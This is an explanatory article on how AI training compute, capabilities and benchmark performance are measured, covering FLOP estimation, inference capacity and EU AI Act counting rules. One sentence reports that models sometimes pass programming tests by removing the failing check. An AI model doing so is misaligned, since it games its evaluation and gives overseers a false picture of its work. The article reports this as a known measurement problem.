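# Measuring AI Inputs, Capabilities and Performance

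## What is measured, and what makes two numbers comparable

The public usually hears about progress in artificial intelligence as a number. It may describe an **input**, such as the computation, data or algorithms a developer uses to make or run a system. It may describe a **capability**, which is what the system can do under stated conditions that let it do its best, or **performance**, which is what the system achieves on a given occasion, whether in a test or in someone's daily work. These measures diverge more often than one might expect. A developer can use ten times the computation and get only a modest improvement, and a model with an excellent test score can be of little help in an office.

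### How a language model is made and used

Most of the AI systems measured today are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. Text enters and leaves the model as *tokens*, chunks that are often part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token.

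Training sets the parameters. In *pretraining*, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The network that won the best-known image-recognition contest of 2012 had 60 million parameters, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The largest language models now have thousands of times as many.

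*Post-training* then shapes the abilities and behaviour of the pretrained model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which estimates the computation behind each stage, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers, sometimes going through them several times. In reinforcement learning, the model generates a group of answers to each prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Part of the training computation therefore goes into generating text. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, found developers' improvements increasingly concentrated in post-training.

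*Inference* is the use of the finished model, whose parameters no longer change. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token takes computation. Many models write out a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and the user can often set how much. Developers also surround models with a *scaffold*, software that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. The same parameters can therefore give quite different results, depending on how long the model runs and what the scaffold provides.

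### Inputs, capability and performance

Suppose a model can fix a bug in a computer program if it has an hour to run the program, read the error messages and try again. With only two minutes, it runs out of time before fixing the bug.

The computation used to train the model (an input) and the model's ability to fix this bug (a capability) are the same in both runs. Only the performance differs. An evaluator who saw the two-minute run and reported that the model "can't fix the bug" would be wrong about the capability, and a manager who read about the one-hour run and then allowed the model two minutes would overestimate its performance.

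The extra time requires more computation. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that experiments with more computation at inference tend to show logarithmic gains at best. Roughly, each doubling of the computation improves the result by the same amount, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much added computation as the last. Some capabilities require so much computation that nobody would pay for them, but they still matter because Epoch AI expects that falling costs or further training may soon make them affordable.

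Computation is the easiest of these quantities to measure. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", names algorithms, data and computation as the inputs that drive AI, and calls computation "unusually quantifiable". Training a model consists of a definite number of additions and multiplications. Researchers can count them from the model's design and the amount of data it processed, or estimate them from the chips and the running time. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. OpenAI aimed only to get within a factor of two or three of the true count.

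A capability cannot be counted in this way. NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, gives "mathematical reasoning" as an example of a *measurement construct*, an abstract concept that evaluators cannot measure directly and must infer from behaviour. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define the construct before they test, and to ask whether the test measures it, a property known as construct validity. According to *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, inferring an ability from behaviour assumes that the ability exists independently of the test and that differences in the ability cause the differences in the answers. If "reasoning" turned out to be a collection of unrelated skills, no single score could measure it.

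A success is also better evidence of a model's capability than a failure is of its absence, since a failure may only mean that the evaluator prompted the model badly or stopped too early. But a success is not proof, and NAAIMES warns that models sometimes pass a programming test by removing the check that was failing. Evaluators also cannot safely assume that a model that succeeds at one task will succeed at similar ones. The same International AI Safety Report found models that excelled at complex problems but failed at counting objects.

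The standard measuring instrument is the *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Each question or task is an *item*. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the classic form, in which researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, allow any method on the training set, and rank the models on the test set.

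### A short history

The word "benchmark" came from computer purchasing, where it meant a program that buyers ran on several machines to decide which one to get, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). In the mid-1980s, American funders were wary of AI research because it had promised too much. Charles Wayne of DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed rigorous testing on shared data as the way to regain their support, according to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2021). DARPA held its first speech-recognition benchmark test in March 1987. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says the poor results helped bring on an AI winter, but *Fairness and Machine Learning* says the winter had already come and the testing programme was the remedy. ImageNet later provided a shared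 benchmark for computer vision. In its yearly contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and the *top-5 error* was the share of photographs for which the right label was missing from a program's five best guesses. In 2012 a neural network, later known as AlexNet, won with an error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, according to *Deep Image* (2015), and neural networks took over the field. In 2018 OpenAI turned attention from scores to inputs, reporting that the computation in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017, doubling every 3.4 months.

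### Four conditions for comparing two numbers

Two numbers are comparable if they have the same unit, follow the same rule for what to include, come from the same test conditions, and use a scale whose ends mean the same thing for both. Computation figures that aren't comparable tend to differ in their units or in what they include, while test scores tend to differ in their test conditions or in what the ends of the scale mean.

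The unit itself can make compute figures hard to compare. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations on most chip makers' specification sheets but as one in some of the software that counts operations, so two correct counts of the same computation can differ by a factor of two. It is also easy to confuse FLOP, an amount of computation, with FLOP/s, a rate. OpenAI's unit, the petaflop/s-day, is an amount equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP.

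The GPU-day is a worse unit because it records that one graphics chip ran for one day but not which chip. Epoch AI gives typical peak speeds of 1.58 trillion operations per second for 2012 and 64.7 trillion for 2021, at the same numerical precision. A GPU-day in 2021 could therefore involve about forty times as much arithmetic as one in 2012.

**The rule for what to include.** *It's All Training* (2026) reports that its language-model project used 16,044 GPU-hours across all jobs, including development. Training took 4,936 of them. Generating text took another 10,804, since the project's models learn from synthetic text written by other models. Producing the final version of that text took 6,145 hours, and the paper attributes the rest of the 16,044 to exploration.

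The right figure for the project's cost depends on what it will be used for. Repeating the project with a known recipe would cost much less than finding the recipe did. Even the largest figure omits 81,264 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced training examples for the helper models.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) counts computation differently. Its figures add up to about 53,000 GPU-hours, excluding tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations (trial runs that change one ingredient to see what it contributes). For one stage, though, they include the time the machines spent starting up and recovering from faults. This total is a little over three times the other project's 16,044, but the ratio doesn't show how much more computation was used, because only the 16,044 includes the team's failures and the chips are different models. The choice of what to count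 can have legal consequences, because the European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models above a set amount of training computation.

The 1987 DARPA speech tests set strict rules for most test conditions. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) prescribed shared sets of 100 recorded sentences and, for the live tests, a particular model of headset microphone and a room with no background speech. Each laboratory had to report results with and without a grammar that limited which word sequences its system considered, and to change nothing else between the two. But each could use its own scoring software, within common rules.

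Under NAAIMES guidance, answers should always be scored the same way for every system, but how the systems produce those answers can vary with the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator who wants to see how models respond to a particular prompt keeps the prompt and settings fixed. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, each needs its own prompt, because one that suits one model may confuse another. "The same conditions" can therefore mean identical settings or an equal effort to get the best out of each system, though equal effort is much harder to check.

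Scores from different publications often aren't comparable in either sense. The amount of reasoning, the number of attempts and the company that hosts the model can all change a result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many benchmarks, notes that the results it takes from outside sources generally don't use the same scaffold for different models. In July 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards agency that Pallett worked for under its former name, took up an old remedy by setting out a programme to test AI models in a closed environment on data their developers haven't seen, with common metrics and scoring.

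**The ends of the scale.** A score of zero ought to mean no ability, but on a multiple-choice test with four options, as Epoch AI notes, pure guessing earns 25%. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the items and guesses at the rest. Its expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a model that can answer 20% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest will score 40% on average. A model that can answer 60% will score 70%, so the score less than doubles when the share of questions the model can answer triples. Neither score is comparable to 40% on a test where the model writes its own answers and guessing earns almost nothing.

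A benchmark becomes *saturated* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI counts many classic benchmarks as saturated, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that remained difficult for a long time. When two models both have near-perfect scores, the benchmark can't show whether they are equally good or one is far better.

Gains are also hard to compare as scores approach the maximum. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning ImageNet errors: 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. The error fell by 11.8 percentage points in the first two years and by 1.3 in the last two, which suggests a ninefold slowdown. As a share of the remaining errors, however, the reductions were 42% and 37%, which is hardly a slowdown. Which reading is right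 depends on how much progress a percentage point represents at each end of the range, and that can't be determined from these figures or from a trained person's error of about 5%.

### Who relies on the numbers

Developers use scores to decide which training methods to keep and which models to release. If a method raises the score without improving the underlying ability, it wastes computation and hurts the developer when users notice. Some developers use such methods knowingly. "Benchmaxxing" is the industry term for prioritizing high scores even while a model lags in the capabilities the benchmarks are meant to measure.

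Buyers have less information to work with. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Buyers want to know how a model will do on their firm's own work, but a benchmark contains only a sample of someone else's questions. In a statistical analysis of 22 models, NIST therefore separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A company that confuses the two can buy the wrong model.

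Small errors in a doubling time compound in a forecast. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves OpenAI's original wording, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months rather than 3.4. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, started from the 3.5-month figure and asked what would happen if the growth continued. Over five years, a doubling time of 3.4 months projects about 40% more computation than one of 3.5 months. A forecaster who had instead assumed Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, would have expected 12-fold growth over the period in which OpenAI found 300,000-fold growth.

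Regulators may let a dangerous model be released without safeguards if a test understates what it can do, or require unnecessary precautions for a harmless one if the test overstates it. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI therefore requires developers' evaluations to be reproducible and their results to hold both within the test and outside it.

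## Counting the computation used to train a model

Developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train a model, so outsiders usually have to estimate it, either from the model's design and training data or from the chips used and how long they ran. OpenAI's 2018 analysis used both methods.

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train counts as potentially posing systemic risk unless shown otherwise. Its developer has extra duties to evaluate it, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out how a developer or regulator could count the FLOP used in training.

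### Counting the operations

Almost all the computation in a language model consists of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the results. For each token the model processes, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. A model with *N* parameters therefore needs about 2*N* FLOP per token for a *forward pass*, the computation that produces a prediction from a token.

Training also needs a *backward pass*, which works out how to change the parameters so that the error shrinks. As *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains, this takes about twice as much work because each layer has to calculate two things: how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and how it depends on the layer's inputs. (The layer before needs the second result for its own calculation.) Each costs another two operations per parameter, which brings the total to six. For *D* training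 tokens, the training compute *C* is then

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

If the model goes through the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) introduced this rule and left out two things to keep it simple. One was part of the work of *attention*, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. The rule misses these comparisons because they involve no parameters, and their number grows with the length of the text. In a model of standard proportions, they add a fraction *S*/(12*d*) to the count, where *S* is the length of the text in tokens and *d* is the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token. At a width of 16,000, they add about 4% for texts of 8,000 tokens and almost 70% for texts of 131,000 tokens.

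Developers have mostly trained on shorter texts. Meta used texts of 131,000 tokens for only about 5% of Llama 3.1 405B's training and texts of about 8,000 tokens for most of the rest. Erben and colleagues compared the simple rule, which gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for this model, with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The 6% gap hardly matters here, but it would grow if developers trained mainly on very long texts.

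Kaplan and colleagues also left out the *embeddings*, the tables that convert tokens into numbers. Looking up a row in a table takes almost no arithmetic, but the tables can hold a large share of a small model's parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database of AI models, calculates layer by layer that training the original 2017 transformer took 7.0 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. The simple rule gives 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> if *N* includes all 213 million parameters, and 6.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> if it excludes the 61 million in the embedding tables.

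In the largest models, embeddings are too small a share to matter. But researchers often train a series of small models and fit a curve to see how fast the error falls as computation grows, and the convention affects that curve. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that the curve's exponent changed from 0.065 to 0.074 depending on the formula used for compute. If the curve is a simple power law, halving the error takes about 43,000 times as much computation with the first exponent and about 12,000 times as much with the second.

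Using the wrong *N* is a much bigger mistake. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called "experts", and sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts aren't used for that token, so *N* shouldn't include their parameters.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this type, shows how much this can matter. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and its pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens. The count is

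6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is 18 times too high. It would also wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, when the correct figure is a third of that threshold.

The rule can also underestimate computation. Many image-recognition networks apply the same parameters at many places in a picture, so each parameter is used in far more than two operations per forward pass. Epoch AI therefore suggests counting a network's connections instead of its parameters. For most language models the two numbers are about the same.

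### Counting the chips

The second method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

*C* = chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation.

The peak is the top speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, and utilisation is the share of it that the training run achieves. No large run gets close to 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and some calculations can't start until others have finished. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%, and Erben and colleagues give a range of 20–60%.

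The DeepSeek report lists 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, or 54 days on the company's 2,048 chips. These were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. At that speed, they would have done 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in those hours. To match the 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> from the first method, they must have run at about 34% of their peak.

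A utilisation rate of 34% is ordinary, so the two counts are consistent. The check isn't quite independent, because the 34% comes from dividing one count by the other. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours would have had to assume a rate of roughly 30–50%, giving a count between 2.9 and 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Still, the comparison is enough to reveal the mistake about the experts, because a count of 6.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> would require the chips to have run at more than 600% of their peak.

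Even when a developer publishes its utilisation, the two methods may be less independent than they look. The usual measure, *model FLOP utilisation*, is the number of tokens the system processes per second divided by the number it could process at peak speed. To calculate that maximum, the developer needs the number of operations per token, which normally comes from the 6*N* rule. If *N* is wrong, both counts contain the same error, so they still agree.

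Which method is better depends on who is counting. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details, because the hardware count depends on utilisation, which an outsider usually has to guess. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware count for regulators. A developer knows its own utilisation, a cloud provider can confirm the chip-hours, and nobody has to reveal the model's design or the size of its training data, which companies guard more closely. The hardware count also includes work that a formula might miss, such as the text a model generates during reinforcement learning. But it can't easily separate one activity from another on the same chips, which is a problem if the law counts only some activities.

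### How far off the estimates are

For 23 models in Epoch AI's database, the developers had disclosed enough information to use both methods. Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a twofold difference would not be unusual. The two sets of estimates also correlate strongly, with an R² of 0.897, but this alone does not show that they agree, because the correlation would be just as strong if one method always gave twice the estimate of the other.

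The study proposes taking the geometric mean of the two figures, which is about 18% away from each when they differ by a factor of 1.4. This is a sensible compromise if there's no reason to trust one figure more than the other. But the actual error could be larger than 18%, because averaging won't correct a wrong assumption that both methods share. The estimates may also be less accurate for other developers, since these 23 were unusually open about what they had done.

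For most of the leading models, the missing information matters more than the choice of method. Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence labels, and intends each band to contain the true value 90% of the time:

| Label | Error band | Range around an estimate of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x either way | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | The developer reports everything, or only the utilisation is missing |
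| Likely | 10x either way | 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> | The chips and running time are known, but not the type of arithmetic |
| Speculative | 31x either way | 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Running time and hardware come from second-hand reports, as for GPT-4 |

The label reflects the least certain of the model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label indicates.

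How much these errors matter depends on the question. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and as of July 2026 the largest run it knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is 150 times as much as DeepSeek-V3, so a threefold error wouldn't change which of the two used more. At fivefold growth a year, a threefold error amounts to about eight months of progress, and a 31-fold error to more than two years. These estimates can support a trend over a decade, but they can't show which of two rival companies used more computation in a given quarter. A speculative estimate anywhere near 10<sup>25</sup> is also almost no help in determining whether a model exceeds the EU's threshold.

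### When equal counts aren't equal

Two models can have the same FLOP count but take different amounts of chip time to train, because some floating-point operations take longer than others. Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and fewer bits mean less precision. Erben and colleagues note that halving the number of bits typically doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second. Epoch AI doesn't adjust for this, so its database counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one.

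Counting all operations equally, regardless of numerical precision, is defensible for predicting what a model can do. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit with the same number of FLOP. But this is a poor way to estimate what the training cost, since the 32-bit model will have occupied the same chips for about twice as long.

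Precision can also cause errors in the hardware count. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for part of its training, and the 8-bit peak of its chips is about twice the 16-bit one. The utilisation of 34% is measured against the 16-bit peak and would be 17% against the 8-bit peak. An outsider who read "8-bit" in the report, looked up the higher peak and applied a normal utilisation of 34% would get 6.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, double the right answer. Data sheets also list a second, higher peak that applies only if half the parameters are zero, so Epoch AI ignores it when estimating training computation.

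Chips usually carry out a multiplication and the addition that follows as a single instruction, the *fused multiply-add*. Chip makers and the 6*ND* rule count this instruction as two operations, but some software counts it as one, which halves the total. A *profiler*, a program that counts a model's operations as it runs, would report only about 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> for DeepSeek-V3 if it counted the instruction as one. Epoch AI also found profilers unreliable because they skip types of operation that their programmers had not included.

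The idea of a FLOP is harder to apply to more radical designs. BitNet models store each parameter in about one bit, which lets them replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest lowering the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16 for such models, which they get by dividing 6 by the 38-fold saving in energy. But the models still perform the additions, and the same study recommends counting the operations a model actually performs. Under that rule, the number should fall by much less.

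### Why FLOP/s is a poor guide to inference capacity

Analysts often measure the world's AI hardware in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The world had more than 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that the capacity added each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

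Such totals work reasonably well for training, where chips process huge batches of text at once and arithmetic takes up much of the time. They work less well for inference, where the chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory for every token of an answer. It does only a couple of operations with each parameter it fetches, unless it is serving many users at once and can use the same parameters for all of them. Long conversations also take up memory, which limits how many users a chip can serve at once. For inference, the size and speed of the memory and the speed of the links between chips therefore often matter more than the speed of the arithmetic.

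In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index to account for this. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) includes memory and communication when comparing chips.

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives the index's figures for Nvidia's GB300, a newer chip than the H100. The GB300 has 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit FLOP/s, but on the index it has roughly 25 times the H100's capacity for running AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. Wiring alone makes a large difference, since a GB300 in a group of 72 linked chips has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300, which uses the same silicon, in a group of eight.

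The choice of measure also changes the trend. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) combines the index with data on chip sales and finds that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecast of how many agents the world could run would have been far too low if it had been based on FLOP/s.

The index has limits. The 25-fold figure is an estimate from a model of one kind of work, and short questions to a chatbot could give a quite different ratio. Capacity also depends on how long users are willing to wait. Nexithon Technologies cites a November 2026 test of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system by the industry consortium MLCommons. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, but each user got only about 32 of them, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its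 first token. With five requests at once, each user got 161 tokens per second, but the system produced only 804 in total, about one-sixtieth as many.

One way around this is to fix the acceptable speed first. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded work by coding agents to find the largest number of agents a system can serve at once, per megawatt, without falling below set speeds. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) replaces a single ranking with a map of which hardware suits which purpose, on the grounds that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

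### Guessing compute from test scores

When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI's last resort is to estimate training compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses the curve to find the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. Using many benchmarks makes the estimate steadier, and Epoch AI checks it by leaving out some of the scores.

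This is reasonable for filling a gap in a database, but it becomes circular when someone uses the estimates to study how compute affects scores. The estimated points lie near the curve because they were calculated from it, so adding them to the graph makes the relationship look tighter without adding evidence for it. Epoch AI warns researchers to exclude them from such analyses.

The method also hides improvements in algorithms. Suppose a company trains a model twice as efficiently as its rivals, using 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The model will score like one trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the database will list that higher figure and the company will appear to have average efficiency. Epoch AI tries to limit the problem by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency, but outsiders don't know how efficiently an undisclosed model was trained.

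Regulators could run into the same difficulty. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare a model's benchmark results with the compute its developer declares, and look more closely if the model does better than expected. But an unusually efficient developer would look the same as one that was hiding part of its computation. The same study cites DeepSeek-V3 as a recent example of getting more capability from less compute, so DeepSeek would have been an obvious suspect. A regulator would need the chip records to tell the two cases apart.

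## Deciding which computation to count

Even with complete chip records, measuring the computation used to train a model requires deciding which work on those chips to count. Before the final training run, a developer may have used a larger model to write practice problems, discarded most of them, trained a separate model to grade answers and abandoned several earlier attempts. Counting all of this work can give a total several times larger than counting only the final run.

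The EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. According to the Act's preamble, this covers activities meant to improve the model before release, such as pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and from August 2026 the Act lets it fine a developer up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

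### What the European Commission counts

Developers should generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes computation used to generate *synthetic data* (training material produced by a model) that the public can't access, even for samples the developer rejects. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The computation for all 100 counts because the developer needed all of them to find the 10.

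Developers need not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell from other public data
- training the parent model in *distillation*, where a model learns to imitate another, usually larger one (the parent, or teacher)
- training *reward models*, separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- evaluations and safety tests that don't improve the model
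- experiments that helped only through what the researchers learned, including failed attempts at generating data

The reason for exempting public data makes sense for text a developer collected from the web, but it is less convincing for text the developer generated and then published, since the developer knows where that text came from.

Rejected samples are also hard to distinguish from failed experiments. If a developer generates a million maths problems and trains on the best tenth, the computation used to generate all of them counts. If it discards the whole million because none are any good, none of that computation counts, though the amount was the same. This is reasonable if the total is meant to indicate what the model can do, because the model learned nothing from the discarded problems, but it would be a bad way to measure what the model cost.

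The Commission may amend or withdraw the guidelines as technology changes. In May 2026 the European Commission's website still offered the July 2025 version.

### A model near the threshold

Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on pretraining, 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> on generating synthetic data and 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> on reinforcement learning. The model also learns from a teacher that took 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. These figures are invented, but the totals show how much depends on the rule:

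| Rule | Sum (in units of 10<sup>24</sup>) | Total | Above 10<sup>25</sup>? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules, synthetic data kept private | 8 + 2 + 1.5 | 1.15 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| EU rules, synthetic data published | 8 + 1.5 | 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| Private data and the teacher's training both count | 8 + 2 + 1.5 + 40 | 5.15 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |

The model is identical in all three rows. Its developer could get below the threshold by publishing the synthetic data, although competitors could then train on it for free.

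Including the teacher makes the total about four and a half times as large. One argument for including it is that the smaller model might be much worse without it. But if the developer trained ten models from the same teacher, their totals would together include 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for the teacher's training, ten times what the chips actually did. Erben and colleagues also point out that nobody has a reliable way to work out how much of one model's training should count towards the abilities of another. The Commission's exemption avoids this problem, but if the developer never releases the teacher, the teacher's 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP won't appear in the total of any released model.

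The Commission also accepts any method of estimation, as long as the developer believes the result is accurate within 30% of the figure it reports. A report of 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> would therefore be acceptable even if the true total were 1.24 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 1.43 × 10<sup>25</sup> could belong to a model on either side of the threshold, and both EU totals in the table fall in that range. Still, 30% is strict compared with what outsiders can achieve, since even Epoch AI's best-documented estimates have a threefold error band.

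### Counting only what depends on the model

Erben and colleagues propose a different test. They count computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state, and exclude the rest. They reason that a dataset any developer could reuse is much like a collection of human writing, no matter who or what produced it.

AlphaGo Zero, an easy case, learned Go by playing against itself, searching many possible continuations before each move. The search took about 5.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per move, whereas training on the resulting move took about 10<sup>11</sup>. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the computation. The study counts the search because the moves were useful mainly for training the version of AlphaGo Zero that produced them.

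The test's result is more complicated for Tülu 405B, a language model whose developer, AllenAI, published its training recipe. In one stage of post-training, AllenAI collected answers from Tülu and other models to a set of prompts, and used another model to grade them. It then paired better answers with worse ones and trained Tülu to favour the better ones. The training procedure compared the probability Tülu gave each answer with the probability given by a frozen earlier copy of Tülu, the *reference model*.

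Other developers could reuse the prompts, answers and grades, so the computation behind them doesn't count. The reference model's probabilities do count, because they are useless for training any other model. Training takes six operations per parameter for each token and the reference model takes two, so for 150 million tokens the total is

8 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (150 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP.

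That is about one part in 80,000 of the 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP used to train the original model. Yet the study reports that this kind of training raised an aggregate test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain is modest, but the training that produced it would barely change a compute total.

Here is how the two approaches differ:

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
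| Answers the model generates during its own reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Private, reusable synthetic data from another model | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Published synthetic data | Need not count | Doesn't count |
| Training a teacher | Need not count | Doesn't count |
| Training a reward model | Need not count | Usually doesn't count |
| Failed experiments | Need not count | Doesn't count |

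Under the study's test, the invented model comes to 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP whether or not its developer publishes the data. This removes the odd incentive to publish, but it also lets a developer shift any amount of computation into generating data without raising the total. The study acknowledges that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

The Commission's rule is hard to apply when developers buy synthetic data from another company's model, as they often do. They can't see the chips that produced the data and usually don't know how large the model is, so they can only guess how much computation to add.

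The two approaches also treat combined models differently. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission counts the training of all the parameters that go into the combination, for a total of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, for a total of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, because they expect the combination mostly to pool abilities the models already have. They concede that a developer could exploit this by joining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no evidence of this.

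To limit paperwork, the study would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of the total. Reinforcement learning is 16% of the invented model's 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so its developer could skip detailed tracking of it. The study argues that such omissions hardly matter when regulators set thresholds a factor of ten apart. That's true for most models, but if a developer tracked 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and left out 19% of the total, the true total would be above 10<sup>25</sup>.

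### The final run and the rest of the research

Neither approach counts failed experiments, so a model's training total can be a small part of what its developer spent on research. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examines this share for several companies. At MiniMax, a Chinese developer, final training runs made up an estimated 12.2% of research and development compute spending in 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Epoch AI considers this similar to OpenAI's share.

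The MiniMax figure leaves out the company's Hailuo video models, whose costs are especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, Hailuo 02, cost $18 million, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. Adding the middle estimate would raise final runs' share of the spending to roughly a fifth, and adding the highest would raise it to roughly a third, which is still a minority.

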